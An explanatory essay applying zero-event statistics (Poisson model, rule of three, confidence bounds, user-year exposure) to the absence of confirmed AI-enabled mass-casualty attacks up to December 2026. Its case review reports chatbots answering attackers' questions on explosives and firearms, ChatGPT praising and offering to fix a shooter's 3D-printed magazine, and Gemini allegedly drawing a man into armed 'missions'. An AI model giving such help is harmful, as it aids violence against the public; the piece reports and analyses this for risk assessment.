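# What can be inferred from zero AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks

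## The question and the record so far

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, on 30 November 2022. As of early December 2026, hundreds of millions of people use such programs. A few of them have used one to prepare a killing, but nobody has confirmed a mass-casualty attack that an AI system made possible. This record could mean that the experts who warned of such attacks overstated the danger, or that four years is too short to tell. Both are claims about the rate of such attacks, meaning the number to expect per year, and fairly simple mathematics can show which rates fit a record of zero.

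Statisticians know this problem from other fields, such as judging the safety of a type of dam that has never failed or a drug that has killed none of its first few hundred patients. A clean record doesn't prove that the risk is zero, but statisticians can calculate how high the true rate could be before such a record would be surprising. The same arithmetic applies to AI, but we must first define what counts as an event, because people now use chatbots to plan quite ordinary crimes, and check that the count really is zero.

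### What counts as an event

People who write about security use "mass casualty" loosely. In a typical example, the trade magazine *Security Management*'s article *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* lists among "mass casualty events" an explosion in Las Vegas that killed only the bomber and a school stabbing in Finland that wounded three girls. Both were serious crimes, but a single rate covering them and an attack on thousands of people would be little help in understanding either.

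A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack that kills or injures more than a stated number of people in a single incident, not counting the attacker. The definition excludes operations by a state's armed forces, regardless of the software used to plan them, and it also excludes accidents. Each attack in a long campaign is counted separately, so a series of small attacks does not qualify even if its total casualties exceed that number.

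The lowest threshold in use comes from two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws require these companies to mitigate the risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage. Only the casualty figure matters here. SB 53 also covers only certain kinds of model conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, so a shooting that someone planned with a chatbot could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people and still fall outside the act.

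Two higher thresholds, more than 10,000 deaths and more than 100,000 deaths, appear in neither law. They represent much larger disasters, above all a large biological attack, a danger for which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish their own thresholds. Any attack that kills more than 100,000 people also passes the two lower thresholds, so both the count of attacks and the true rate can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises.

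The attack must also be AI-enabled, meaning that without the AI system it would probably have failed, not been tried or done much less harm. If the attacker merely used a chatbot, the attack is AI-assisted. The difference is uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that the AI system provides over other sources of help, such as a search engine, a printed manual or an experienced friend. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact that is also on the first page of search results saves a few minutes but gets little uplift.

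OpenAI made roughly this argument after the Las Vegas explosion. According to the American magazine Mother Jones, a spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT had responded with information already publicly available on the internet. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but whether the information was already available is the right question, and the answer will not always be yes. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist use. The non-profit judged that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. But testers submitted these prompts, and an attack is AI-enabled only if such help reaches someone who would otherwise have failed or given up, and who then carries out the attack.

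A chatbot can also enable an attack without providing technical uplift, by leading someone to attempt it. A lawsuit against Google, also described by Mother Jones, concerns a man in Florida whom Google's chatbot Gemini allegedly drew into a delusion and sent on armed "missions", one of which brought him close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. He later killed himself. If he had carried out the attack and the allegations had held up in court, it would have been AI-enabled even if Gemini had taught him nothing about weapons, because he would not have tried it without the chatbot.

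The definition includes "probably" because it depends on comparing what an attacker did with a chatbot to what the same attacker would have done without it, and nobody can observe the second case. Investigators can recover chat logs and establish what a person asked and what the chatbot answered. Whether the answer made the difference is a judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases.

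### The record to December 2026

The table lists the best-known attacks since ChatGPT's release in which police, prosecutors, reporters or researchers have documented or alleged the use of an AI system. The death counts exclude attackers.

| Date | Place | Deaths | Documented or alleged AI contribution | AI-enabled, over 50 killed or seriously injured? | AI-enabled, over 10,000 deaths? | AI-enabled, over 100,000 deaths? |
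|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (inferred) | Kukawa, Nigeria (probable) | Unknown | Advice on crossing the trenches around an army base | Open | No | No |
| January 2025 | Las Vegas, United States | 0 | Answers about explosives and avoiding surveillance | No | No | No |
| April 2025 | Florida State University, United States | 2 | Answers about timing and handling a gun | No | No | No |
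| May 2025 | Palm Springs, United States | 0 | Answers about explosives | No | No | No |
| May 2025 | Pirkkala, Finland | 0 | Months of research on tactics and concealment | No | No | No |
| November 2025 | Delhi, India | 11 | Research on a device other than the one that exploded | No | No | No |
| February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge, Canada | 8 | Advice on guns and a homemade gun part | No | No | No |

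Most of these cases had too few victims to count as mass-casualty attacks. The bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs killed only themselves. American prosecutors said in June 2025 that the Palm Springs bomber, who attacked a fertility clinic, had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The gunman at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. He had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, and about three minutes before he began firing, he asked it how to get a shotgun ready to fire. Whether that last answer made a difference is debatable, but an attack with eight victims would not count either way.

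The most serious of the North American cases was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old shot her mother and brother at home and then six people at a school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reviewed material from her chat history and found repeated conversations about building and using firearms between June 2025 and February 2026. ChatGPT had praised a photograph of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and offered to help when the part later failed under load. Such help is closer to uplift than answering a question about opening hours. If that magazine was in the gun, and if a smaller one would have saved lives, the third condition of the definition (much less harm without the AI system) might apply.

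The case still has too few casualties to meet the statutory threshold of more than 50. Eight people died and two more were severely wounded. Mother Jones also reports dozens of others "injured and traumatized", and counting psychological trauma as serious injury might bring the total closer to the threshold, but that would stretch the statute's wording a long way.

The car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more people, but its link to AI is weak. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), which misdates the blast by a year, gives the death toll as 11 and reports the Indian investigators' allegation that one of the accused used ChatGPT for research on a rocket-borne explosive. According to India TV (2026), the group tested that rocket in a forest in Kashmir, whereas the Delhi bomb was in a car. Research on the rocket could have helped with the car bomb, but the investigators'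 public allegations tie ChatGPT only to the rocket, and on that evidence the attack was at most AI-assisted. The accounts are vague about the number of injured, but a higher number would not make the attack AI-enabled.

Lists of this kind have grown fast. In an article on a United Nations report of May 2025, Koithara wrote in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* that no confirmed cases of AI use in terrorist attacks had emerged. By 1 July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had documented more than 30 public cases in which an AI system served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures came up again in November, when a British public inquiry heard evidence on the subject. Novinky.cz's Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* ("AI helped plan attacks. More than 70 dead confirmed", 2026)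 also gave them.

The tally does not fully support the headline. Seventy people died in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI, but this does not show that AI caused their deaths. The 30 cases average between two and three deaths each. Tumbler Ridge, Delhi and Florida State University together account for 21 deaths, so a single attack with more than 50 would have to account for practically all the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, but Tech Against Terrorism has given only a total for deaths, and the statutory threshold also includes serious injuries.

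The count of mass-casualty attacks excludes foiled plots. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, opens with a case from late August, when police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with help from AI. Such arrests are some evidence of how many people are trying to carry out attacks.

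The hardest evidence to dismiss comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, published a study in July 2026 based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram. The defectors told her that both factions of the movement had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems to plan raids, fix weapons and improve explosives, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*.

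One episode fits the definition of AI-enabled better than anything in North America or Europe. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, trenches around a Nigerian army base had stopped a motorcycle assault by Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the factions. Its commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders could get across. Eighteen fighters reportedly died practising the technique, eight mastered it, and a later assault got across the trenches that had stopped the earlier one.

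The database has no figure for victims of that assault. Its editors inferred the date by matching Juelich's account to a news report about a raid on the town of Kukawa in November 2024. The report's headline described a decisive defeat of the attackers, which does not suggest a massacre. Juelich had no forensic evidence or platform records and could not corroborate several of the claims. Her study records what former members believed, and she cautions that it cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities.

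Still, the episode is one of many that the defectors described, in a war where large raids are common. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" for such groups, more likely to make familiar kinds of attack work better than to produce new ones. A former fighter quoted there says that his side used to send 200 men and lose 60, and learned with the help of AI that 20 are sometimes enough. Such tactics spare the attackers, but nobody has established how they affect the number of victims, so we can't rule out that a raid planned with a chatbot has left more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.

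At the statutory threshold, then, there are zero confirmed cases and one or more possible ones. News reports from October and November 2026 gave more evidence about earlier attacks. No new attack near that size appears to have come to light, although a raid in a remote war zone can take a long time to be reported.

The doubt about Nigeria does not apply at a threshold of more than 10,000 deaths. The whole insurgency has killed somewhat more than 35,000 people, and no single raid killed anywhere near 10,000. An attack of that size would also be hard to overlook, although its cause or AI's part in it might go unrecognised for a time. The count is securely zero at this threshold, and the calculations from here on use it. The count is also zero at more than 100,000 deaths.

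The higher threshold makes the absence of attacks less informative. The deadliest terrorist attack on record, that of 11 September 2001, killed just under 3,000 people. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. No terrorist passed the 10,000 mark in the decades before chatbots existed, so four more years without such an attack are roughly what one would have predicted with or without AI.

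### Rate, exposure and the Poisson model

To infer risk from a count of attacks, we need a rate and an exposure. The rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of qualifying attacks per year worldwide. A rate of 0.1 means an average of one attack every ten years, not necessarily at regular intervals. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an attack that the count covers. We can measure it in years, in years of chatbot use added up across users, or in attempts. When the unit is years, the symbol for exposure is T.

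The Poisson model connects the two. If a house has a power cut once every two years on average, λ is 0.5 per year. How likely is the household to go four years without one?

Divide the four years into their 1,461 days. On any given day the chance of a power cut is 0.5 divided by 365.25, or about 0.00137, which leaves a chance of 0.99863 that the lights stay on. If what happens on one day has no influence on the next, the chance of getting through all the days is 0.99863 multiplied by itself 1,461 times over, and that comes to about 0.135. Hours or minutes would do as well as days. As the slices get thinner, the answer settles on a simple formula:

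$$P(\text{no event in } T \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. For the house, λT is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and e to the power of −2 is again 0.135. Roughly one household in seven with this rather poor supply would go four years without a power cut, and might well conclude that the supply was excellent.

The formula assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. Neither assumption quite holds for attacks. Attackers imitate each other, and because the chatbots of late 2022 were far weaker than those of 2026, any attack rate that AI affects has probably changed. The model is still the natural starting point because it has only one unknown number and can be corrected later for missed attacks, delays and a changing rate.

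The running case has the same exposure as the house, T = 4 years, from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to early December 2026. The number of recorded AI-enabled attacks with more than 10,000 deaths in that period is zero. Under the Poisson model, the chance of recording none is e^(−4λ), where λ is the true yearly rate. If the rate were one attack a year, that chance would be about 1.8 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against such a rate. If it were one attack a decade, the chance would be 67 per cent, so the record is only weak evidence against that rate.

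## The upper limit that zero events gives

The 95% upper bound is the highest attack rate that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attacks. The 5 per cent cutoff is a convention, as no natural line separates rates that fit the record from rates that don't. For the four years since ChatGPT's release, the bound is about 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months.

### Separate trials

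The arithmetic is easiest to follow with separate trials, such as patients who all have the same chance p of some harm. Each patient has a chance of 1 − p of escaping it so, as with the days in the power-cut example, the chance that all n patients escape is 1 − p to the power of n. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Newman and Kohn's textbook chapter *Understanding P-values and confidence intervals* uses the example of a new drug that 60 people take without a serious side effect. The 60th root of 0.05 is about 0.951, so the upper limit, p, is about 4.9 per cent. If the drug seriously harmed one patient in 20, there would still be nearly a one in 20 chance of seeing no serious side effects in a trial of this size.

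Few people can take a 60th root in their heads, but logarithms provide a shortcut. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) = -\ln(20) = -2.996$$

The logarithm of 1 − p is equal to −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on. When p is small, its square and higher powers are tiny, and we can drop everything after the first term. That leaves np ≈ 2.996, or

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

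This is the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, and the 20 comes from choosing 5 per cent, or one in 20. For the 60 patients, the rule gives 5 per cent instead of 4.9.

The rule always gives a higher figure than the exact calculation because the dropped terms all have the same sign. With 20 patients it gives 15 per cent, while the exact answer is 14. With two patients it gives 150 per cent, which is impossible, so very small samples need the exact formula.

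Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples, about the contrast agents that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent was known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one had caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8 per cent, 12 times the risk of the old one. The old agent would have had a 78 per cent chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the absence of reactions to the new one was little evidence that it was safer.

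Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder a decade later, when keyhole surgery was spreading quickly. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, they collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The rule of three gave an upper limit on the true risk of between 0.4% and 12%, depending on the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare such an operation the "method of choice" based on a single series.

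Jovanovic and Levy proposed a variant in 1997 that divides by n + 1 instead of n. They derived it by assuming that every value of p is equally plausible before the first trial. The change matters only in small samples. Winkler and colleagues calculate that for the 167 patients it lowers the bound only from 1.796 to 1.786 per cent.

### A rate over time

Attacks do not come in numbered trials. An attack could happen at any moment, so we go back to the Poisson formula and again set the chance of silence to 5 per cent:

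$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives λT = ln(20) = 2.996, and therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{2.996}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The only approximation here is rounding 2.996 to 3, so the formula works as well for short periods as for long ones.

With T = 4, the bound is 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year. Since λT is the expected number of attacks over the whole period, the bound is always the rate at which we would have expected three. If the true rate were 0.75 a year, we would have expected three AI-enabled attacks with more than 10,000 deaths between November 2022 and December 2026, and the chance of seeing none would have been one in 20.

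At a rate of 0.75 attacks a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53 per cent. This is lower than 75 per cent because some years would have two or more attacks. We can check the figure by treating each of the four years as a separate trial that either has an attack or doesn't. The exact formula is then (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, where p is the chance of an attack in a given year, and it also gives 53 per cent.

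The result depends on the Poisson model's assumption of a steady rate, and on measuring exposure in years rather than in users or attempts.

### The level of confidence

The choice of 5 per cent is arbitrary. Someone who wants to be more certain can use the rate at which zero attacks would have had only a 1 per cent chance, which gives a higher bound. The table gives the bound for the running case at three levels of confidence. The figures for λT come from *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table on Hanley's website at McGill University.

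| Confidence | One-sided λT | One-sided bound, attacks a year | Two-sided λT | Two-sided bound, attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.58 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.69 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.15 | 5.30 | 1.32 |

The two-sided figures exist because statisticians usually want a range with a lower and an upper end. For a 95% range, they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower end is also zero, and no true rate can be below that, so the only possible error is at the upper end. A one-sided bound allows the full 5% there and gives an upper limit of 3.00, while a two-sided range still allows only 2.5% and gives 3.69.

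Both versions are commonly called "95%". According to GraphPad's software guide *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, the program's "95%" range for a count of zero provides 97.5% confidence, which keeps it consistent with the ranges for other counts. The statistician Martin Bland does the same in his note *Detecting a single event*, which gives an upper limit of 3.6 per cent for zero events in 100 cases, where the rule of three gives 3 per cent. So two analysts can publish 0.75 and 0.92 for the same four years and both be correct. The one-sided version fits better here because, with zero events, the only open question is how high the rate could be.

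Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% cuts the accepted chance of error to a fifth but raises the bound by only about half, from 0.75 to 1.15. The bound is high mainly because the observation period is short, at four years.

### Why the bound is not an estimate

Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk", which is a little misleading because higher rates are still possible. At those rates, the chance of seeing zero events would be less than one in 20.

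Treating the bound as a best guess would be worse. The rate that best fits a record of zero events is zero, because no other rate makes that record certain. Zero isn't a sensible forecast either, but it shows how far the bound is from an estimate. The formula uses only the length of the period without events. Four years without an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 10,000 people give a bound of 0.75 a year, and the bound is the same if the threshold is 100,000 deaths. It is also the same for four years without an asteroid hitting Paris, though nobody would expect three such strikes every four years.

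People sometimes use the bound as an estimate to be cautious, but this can backfire. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The question was how likely she was to be ill, given that about 13,000 babies had taken the test before her, all with correct negative results.

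The chance that Casey was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. The rule of three put the false-alarm rate at up to 3/13,000. With that rate, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the chance was just under 2 per cent. With a rate of zero, it was 100 per cent. Her father and his colleagues consulted medical experts, estimated one false alarm in 14,000 tests, and got about 5 per cent. The seemingly cautious upper limit would have led her parents to underestimate the danger, because a higher rate of false alarms makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness.

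Adding bounds together also gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose we divide the world into ten regions, each of which has had four years without an attack. The bound for each region is 0.75 attacks a year, so the total is 7.5. But the world as a whole has also had four years without an attack, so its bound is 0.75. Each regional bound is pessimistic, and adding them compounds the pessimism. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts this compounding among the rule's main shortcomings. Adding separate bounds for biological, chemical and cyber attacks creates the same problem.

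The most common mistake is to read the 95 per cent as the probability that the true rate is below 0.75. Hanley (2026), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, observes that users still often misinterpret such ranges despite statisticians' warnings, more than 40 years after his paper with Lippman-Hand.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If many analysts used it on many different risks, at least 95 per cent of their bounds would be above the true rate. The share is often higher, because some true rates are too low for the method to miss. Four years of data can never produce a bound below 0.75 attacks a year, since even one attack would raise it, so if the true rate is one attack a century, the bound can't be too low. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, a set of course notes from 1997, makes the same point about the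 two-sided version, whose upper limit for λT is never less than 3.69.

To get a probability for the rate, we also need to know how plausible the different rates were before the period without attacks began. Newman and Kohn explain this with a bag that contains nineteen oranges and one grapefruit. A fruit picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being an orange. If the person who picked it says it feels large for an orange, that chance goes down, although the method of picking hasn't changed.

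For AI-enabled attacks with more than 10,000 deaths, the record from before chatbots already made a rate of 0.75 a year hard to believe in 2022. Most people should now be well over 95 per cent sure that the true rate is lower. But that confidence comes largely from what they knew beforehand, and the four years without such an attack have added only a little to it.

### When a bound is reassuring

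Physicists argued about this around the year 2000, over a much larger danger. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start a new particle collider, and some people worried that it might create a hypothetical particle called a "killer strangelet", which would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical case against this convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. One group, Dar and colleagues, reasoned that if such collisions produced killer strangelets, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. They put the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's ten years of operation below two in 100 million.

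Kent (2003), a Cambridge physicist, did not think this number was reassuring enough on its own. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* pointed out that it was an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The evidence was consistent with a risk of zero, and zero was the correct answer if current theory was right. But someone who relies on the bound alone knows only that the risk is no higher than the bound, so they should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew it was exactly that high.

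He thought that the collider failed this test. The Earth had about six billion people, so a two in 100 million risk of destroying it amounted to 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had also written that their bound made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, each with a risk of up to two in 100 million, so the bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

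Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. It would be absurd if the result were a forecast, but Kent used the 120 deaths only as an upper limit. Anyone who offers a bound as proof of safety has to be willing to accept the deaths expected if the risk is as high as the bound allows.

A more serious objection is that his test is very strict. Any new technology has a short record and therefore a high bound, so a society that relied on this test alone would never adopt one. Kent partly allows for this by accepting that a weak bound can help other arguments make a convincing case for safety, and that large benefits may justify some risk. But he rejects the claim that the bound is enough by itself.

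The four years without an AI-enabled attack fail Kent's test by a wide margin. If we knew that the rate was 0.75 attacks a year, each with more than 10,000 deaths, we would expect more than 7,500 deaths a year, about two and a half times the toll of 11 September 2001, and nobody would call that acceptable. An AI company that wanted to relax its safeguards because nothing has happened so far, or a government deciding whether it needs to regulate, would therefore need other evidence that the danger is small, for example about what AI models can do or how many people are trying to misuse them. But failing the test is not evidence that the rate is anywhere near 0.75.

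### What a first attack would change

Suppose one AI-enabled attack had killed more than 10,000 people in November 2026, shortly before the four years ended. How much would the figures change?

The upper bound is now the rate at which a count of zero or one would have a 5 per cent chance. Under the Poisson model, the chance of exactly one attack is λT × e^(−λT), so we have to solve

$$e^{-\lambda T}(1 + \lambda T) = 0.05$$

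The answer is λT = 4.74. There is now a lower bound as well, the rate at which even one attack would have been a one in 20 surprise. For that we set the chance of at least one attack to 5 per cent:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$$

This gives λT = 0.05, or 0.051 with one more digit. Dividing by four years turns both into yearly rates.

| | No attack in four years | One attack in four years |
|---|---|---|
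| Lower bound | 0 | 0.013 a year (one every 78 years) |
| Best-fitting rate | 0 | 0.25 a year (one every 4 years) |
| Upper bound | 0.75 a year (one every 16 months) | 1.19 a year (one every 10 months) |

A single attack would raise the upper bound by a little more than half, a small change given that it would be the deadliest terrorist attack in history. The lower bound would change more. A count of zero is consistent with such attacks being impossible, or with their happening once in 10,000 years. One attack would show that they are possible, and at a rate of one in 10,000 years, the chance of an attack during the period observed would be only about one in 2,500.

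Even so, a single attack would leave the rate very uncertain. The upper bound would be more than 90 times the lower one, and we could not tell from the record alone whether to expect the next attack within a year or within a lifetime. The upper bound would also depend on when the attack came. If it came at the end of 2030, after another four years without one, the upper bound would be 4.74/8, or 0.59 a year, which is lower than today's bound with no attacks.

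Such comparisons should use the same type of bound before and after. Newman and Kohn extend the rule of three to numerators of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 for zero, one, two, three and four events. But the 3 is the one-sided figure, while the numbers for two or more events are close to the two-sided ones. Using the list to compare no attacks with two therefore exaggerates the difference, because the one-sided figure for two events is 6.3 rather than 7.

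One of the raids in Nigeria may have been an AI-enabled attack that passed the lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If investigators confirmed this, the figures for one attack would apply at that threshold, and the range would change from 0–0.75 attacks a year to 0.013–1.19.

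## What to count: years, users or attempts

The bound of 0.75 attacks a year depends only on how long we have gone without an attack, so it would be the same if ChatGPT had a thousand users or a billion. This seems to ignore most of the evidence, because people have had billions of conversations with chatbots since 2022, and nobody has traced an attack with more than 10,000 deaths to any of them. We would call a drug extremely safe if it had harmed none of its first two billion patients.

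The objection is correct that any individual user's chance of carrying out such an attack with a chatbot's help must be tiny. But we want the rate for the whole world, which we get by multiplying that chance by the number of users. This cancels nearly all of the reduction in risk that the large sample seemed to show.

### Two billion user-years

A user-year is one person using a product for one year. OpenAI does not publish a total for ChatGPT, but it has announced weekly user counts of 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The table's figure for December 2026, 1.2 billion, is an assumption. Each row gives the average number of weekly users multiplied by the length of the period, assuming that the number grew in a straight line between these dates.

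| Period | Weekly users, start to end | Months | User-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to November 2023 | 0 to 100 million | 11 | 46 million |
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | 10 | 125 million |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | 6 | 150 million |
| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 million | 7 | 350 million |
| October 2025 to December 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 14 | 1,167 million |
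| Total | | 48 | 1,838 million |

The total is probably a little low, because ChatGPT gained much of its first 100 million users within months of its release, but two billion is close enough. By the rule of three, zero attacks in two billion user-years give a 95% upper bound of 1.5 attacks per billion user-years (3 divided by 2 billion).

With 1.2 billion people now using ChatGPT, a rate of 1.5 attacks per billion user-years would mean 1.8 attacks a year. The bound for the coming year has therefore risen from 0.75 attacks to 1.8, even though we have added two billion user-years of evidence.

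The reason is that the worldwide rate is a product:

$$\lambda = N \times r$$

Here N is the number of users and r is the yearly rate of attacks per user. If the average number of users over the T years of silence was M, the exposure is M × T user-years and the bound on r is 3/(MT). Multiplying by the current number of users gives

$$\lambda \le N \times \frac{3}{MT} = \frac{3}{T} \times \frac{N}{M}$$

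The first factor, 3/T, is the old bound of 0.75. The second, N/M, is the current number of users divided by the average over the whole period. Two billion user-years over four years is an average of 500 million users, so N/M is 1.2 billion divided by 500 million, or 2.4, and the new bound is 2.4 × 0.75, or 1.8. If the number of users had been constant, N/M would be 1 and the bound would still be 0.75, however many users there were.

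Counting smaller units doesn't lower the yearly bound either. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year, the exposure is two trillion messages and the bound is 1.5 attacks per trillion messages. At that rate, 1.2 billion users send 1.2 trillion messages a year, so the bound is again 1.8 attacks a year. Adding the users of Claude, Gemini and other chatbots would lower the bound per user but raise the number of users to multiply it by.

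Suppose exactly five people in the world would carry out such an attack if a chatbot helped them. If the chatbot has a million users, including these five, one user in 200,000 is dangerous. If it grows to a billion users, the share falls to one in 200 million. The average user is then a thousand times less dangerous, but only because 999 million harmless people have joined, and the number of dangerous users is still five.

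Whether 0.75 or 1.8 is the better bound for the coming year depends on who the new users are. The higher figure assumes that each new user adds as much risk as each earlier one did. This would be wrong if people who want to commit mass murder were quick to try chatbots and nearly all had access by 2023, because later growth would then have added almost only harmless users. The record of zero attacks can't show whether that happened. The remaining calculations use the simpler bound of 0.75.

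User-years are still useful for other questions, such as which of two products is more dangerous. Suppose one chatbot was used in 20 attacks over a billion user-years, and a smaller competitor was used in 10 over 100 million. The smaller one has half as many cases but five times the rate per user-year, which might reflect weaker safeguards or a different kind of customer.

They also show how much of a trend comes from growth in users alone. On the figures above, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between February 2025 and December 2026. If the number of AI-assisted attacks per year also tripled, that would not show that chatbots had become more dangerous per user. The lengthening lists of such attacks are not evidence of more capable models unless the number of attacks per user has also risen.

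### Where parallel trials add up

In some fields, such as self-driving cars, running many trials at once can replace a long wait. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. These figures are taken from an Engineering.com article about the report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

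This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far, and a thousand cars would take about one and a quarter. The calculation doesn't depend on which car drives which mile.

Miles add up in this way because a car can crash on any of them. If the software has a flaw that kills someone once in 50 million miles, 275 million miles of ordinary driving will probably expose it. Most conversations with a chatbot, such as requests for a lasagne recipe, don't test whether it would help a terrorist, however many there are.

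The per-mile figure also shows whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, which is what people want to know about them. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If self-driving cars took over all of that driving and killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, they would kill more than 30,000 people a year. That total is alarming too, but human drivers with the same rate would have killed just as many. AI-enabled attacks, by definition, come on top of those that would have happened anyway, so their total number is what matters.

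Even for cars, the calculation requires the trials to be similar. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, defended the RAND reasoning in a message that Jones (2025) quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini's condition was that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Chatbots don't meet that condition because their developers replace the models every few months.

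Strigini had been working on the problem for more than 30 years. In the early 1990s, aircraft makers were handing more and more of the flying to computers, and a common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show by testing that a program met such a standard. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing. If t₀ is the time it has run so far, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

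$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give the system only even odds of lasting another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more.

One failure per billion hours is a sensible standard for aircraft because they fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. That implies some 100 million hours of flying, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The per-user bound is misleading for the same reason, since a small risk per user has to be multiplied by the number of users.

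In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) converted a limit on failures per flight into a limit per input. Their example is a control program that receives ten inputs a second and must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so the chance of failure on each one must be below about 2.8 in a quadrillion. Even a bound of one in a trillion per input would be about 360 times too high to meet the standard.

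The two NASA researchers also calculated how much parallel testing would help. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of such a system, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in copies cuts the wait to a tenth, as with the cars. But these systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

When many copies of a system are already in use, they can build up an impressive reliability record. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The switches were handling real calls, so their operating time counted as exposure to the failures the telephone company cared about.

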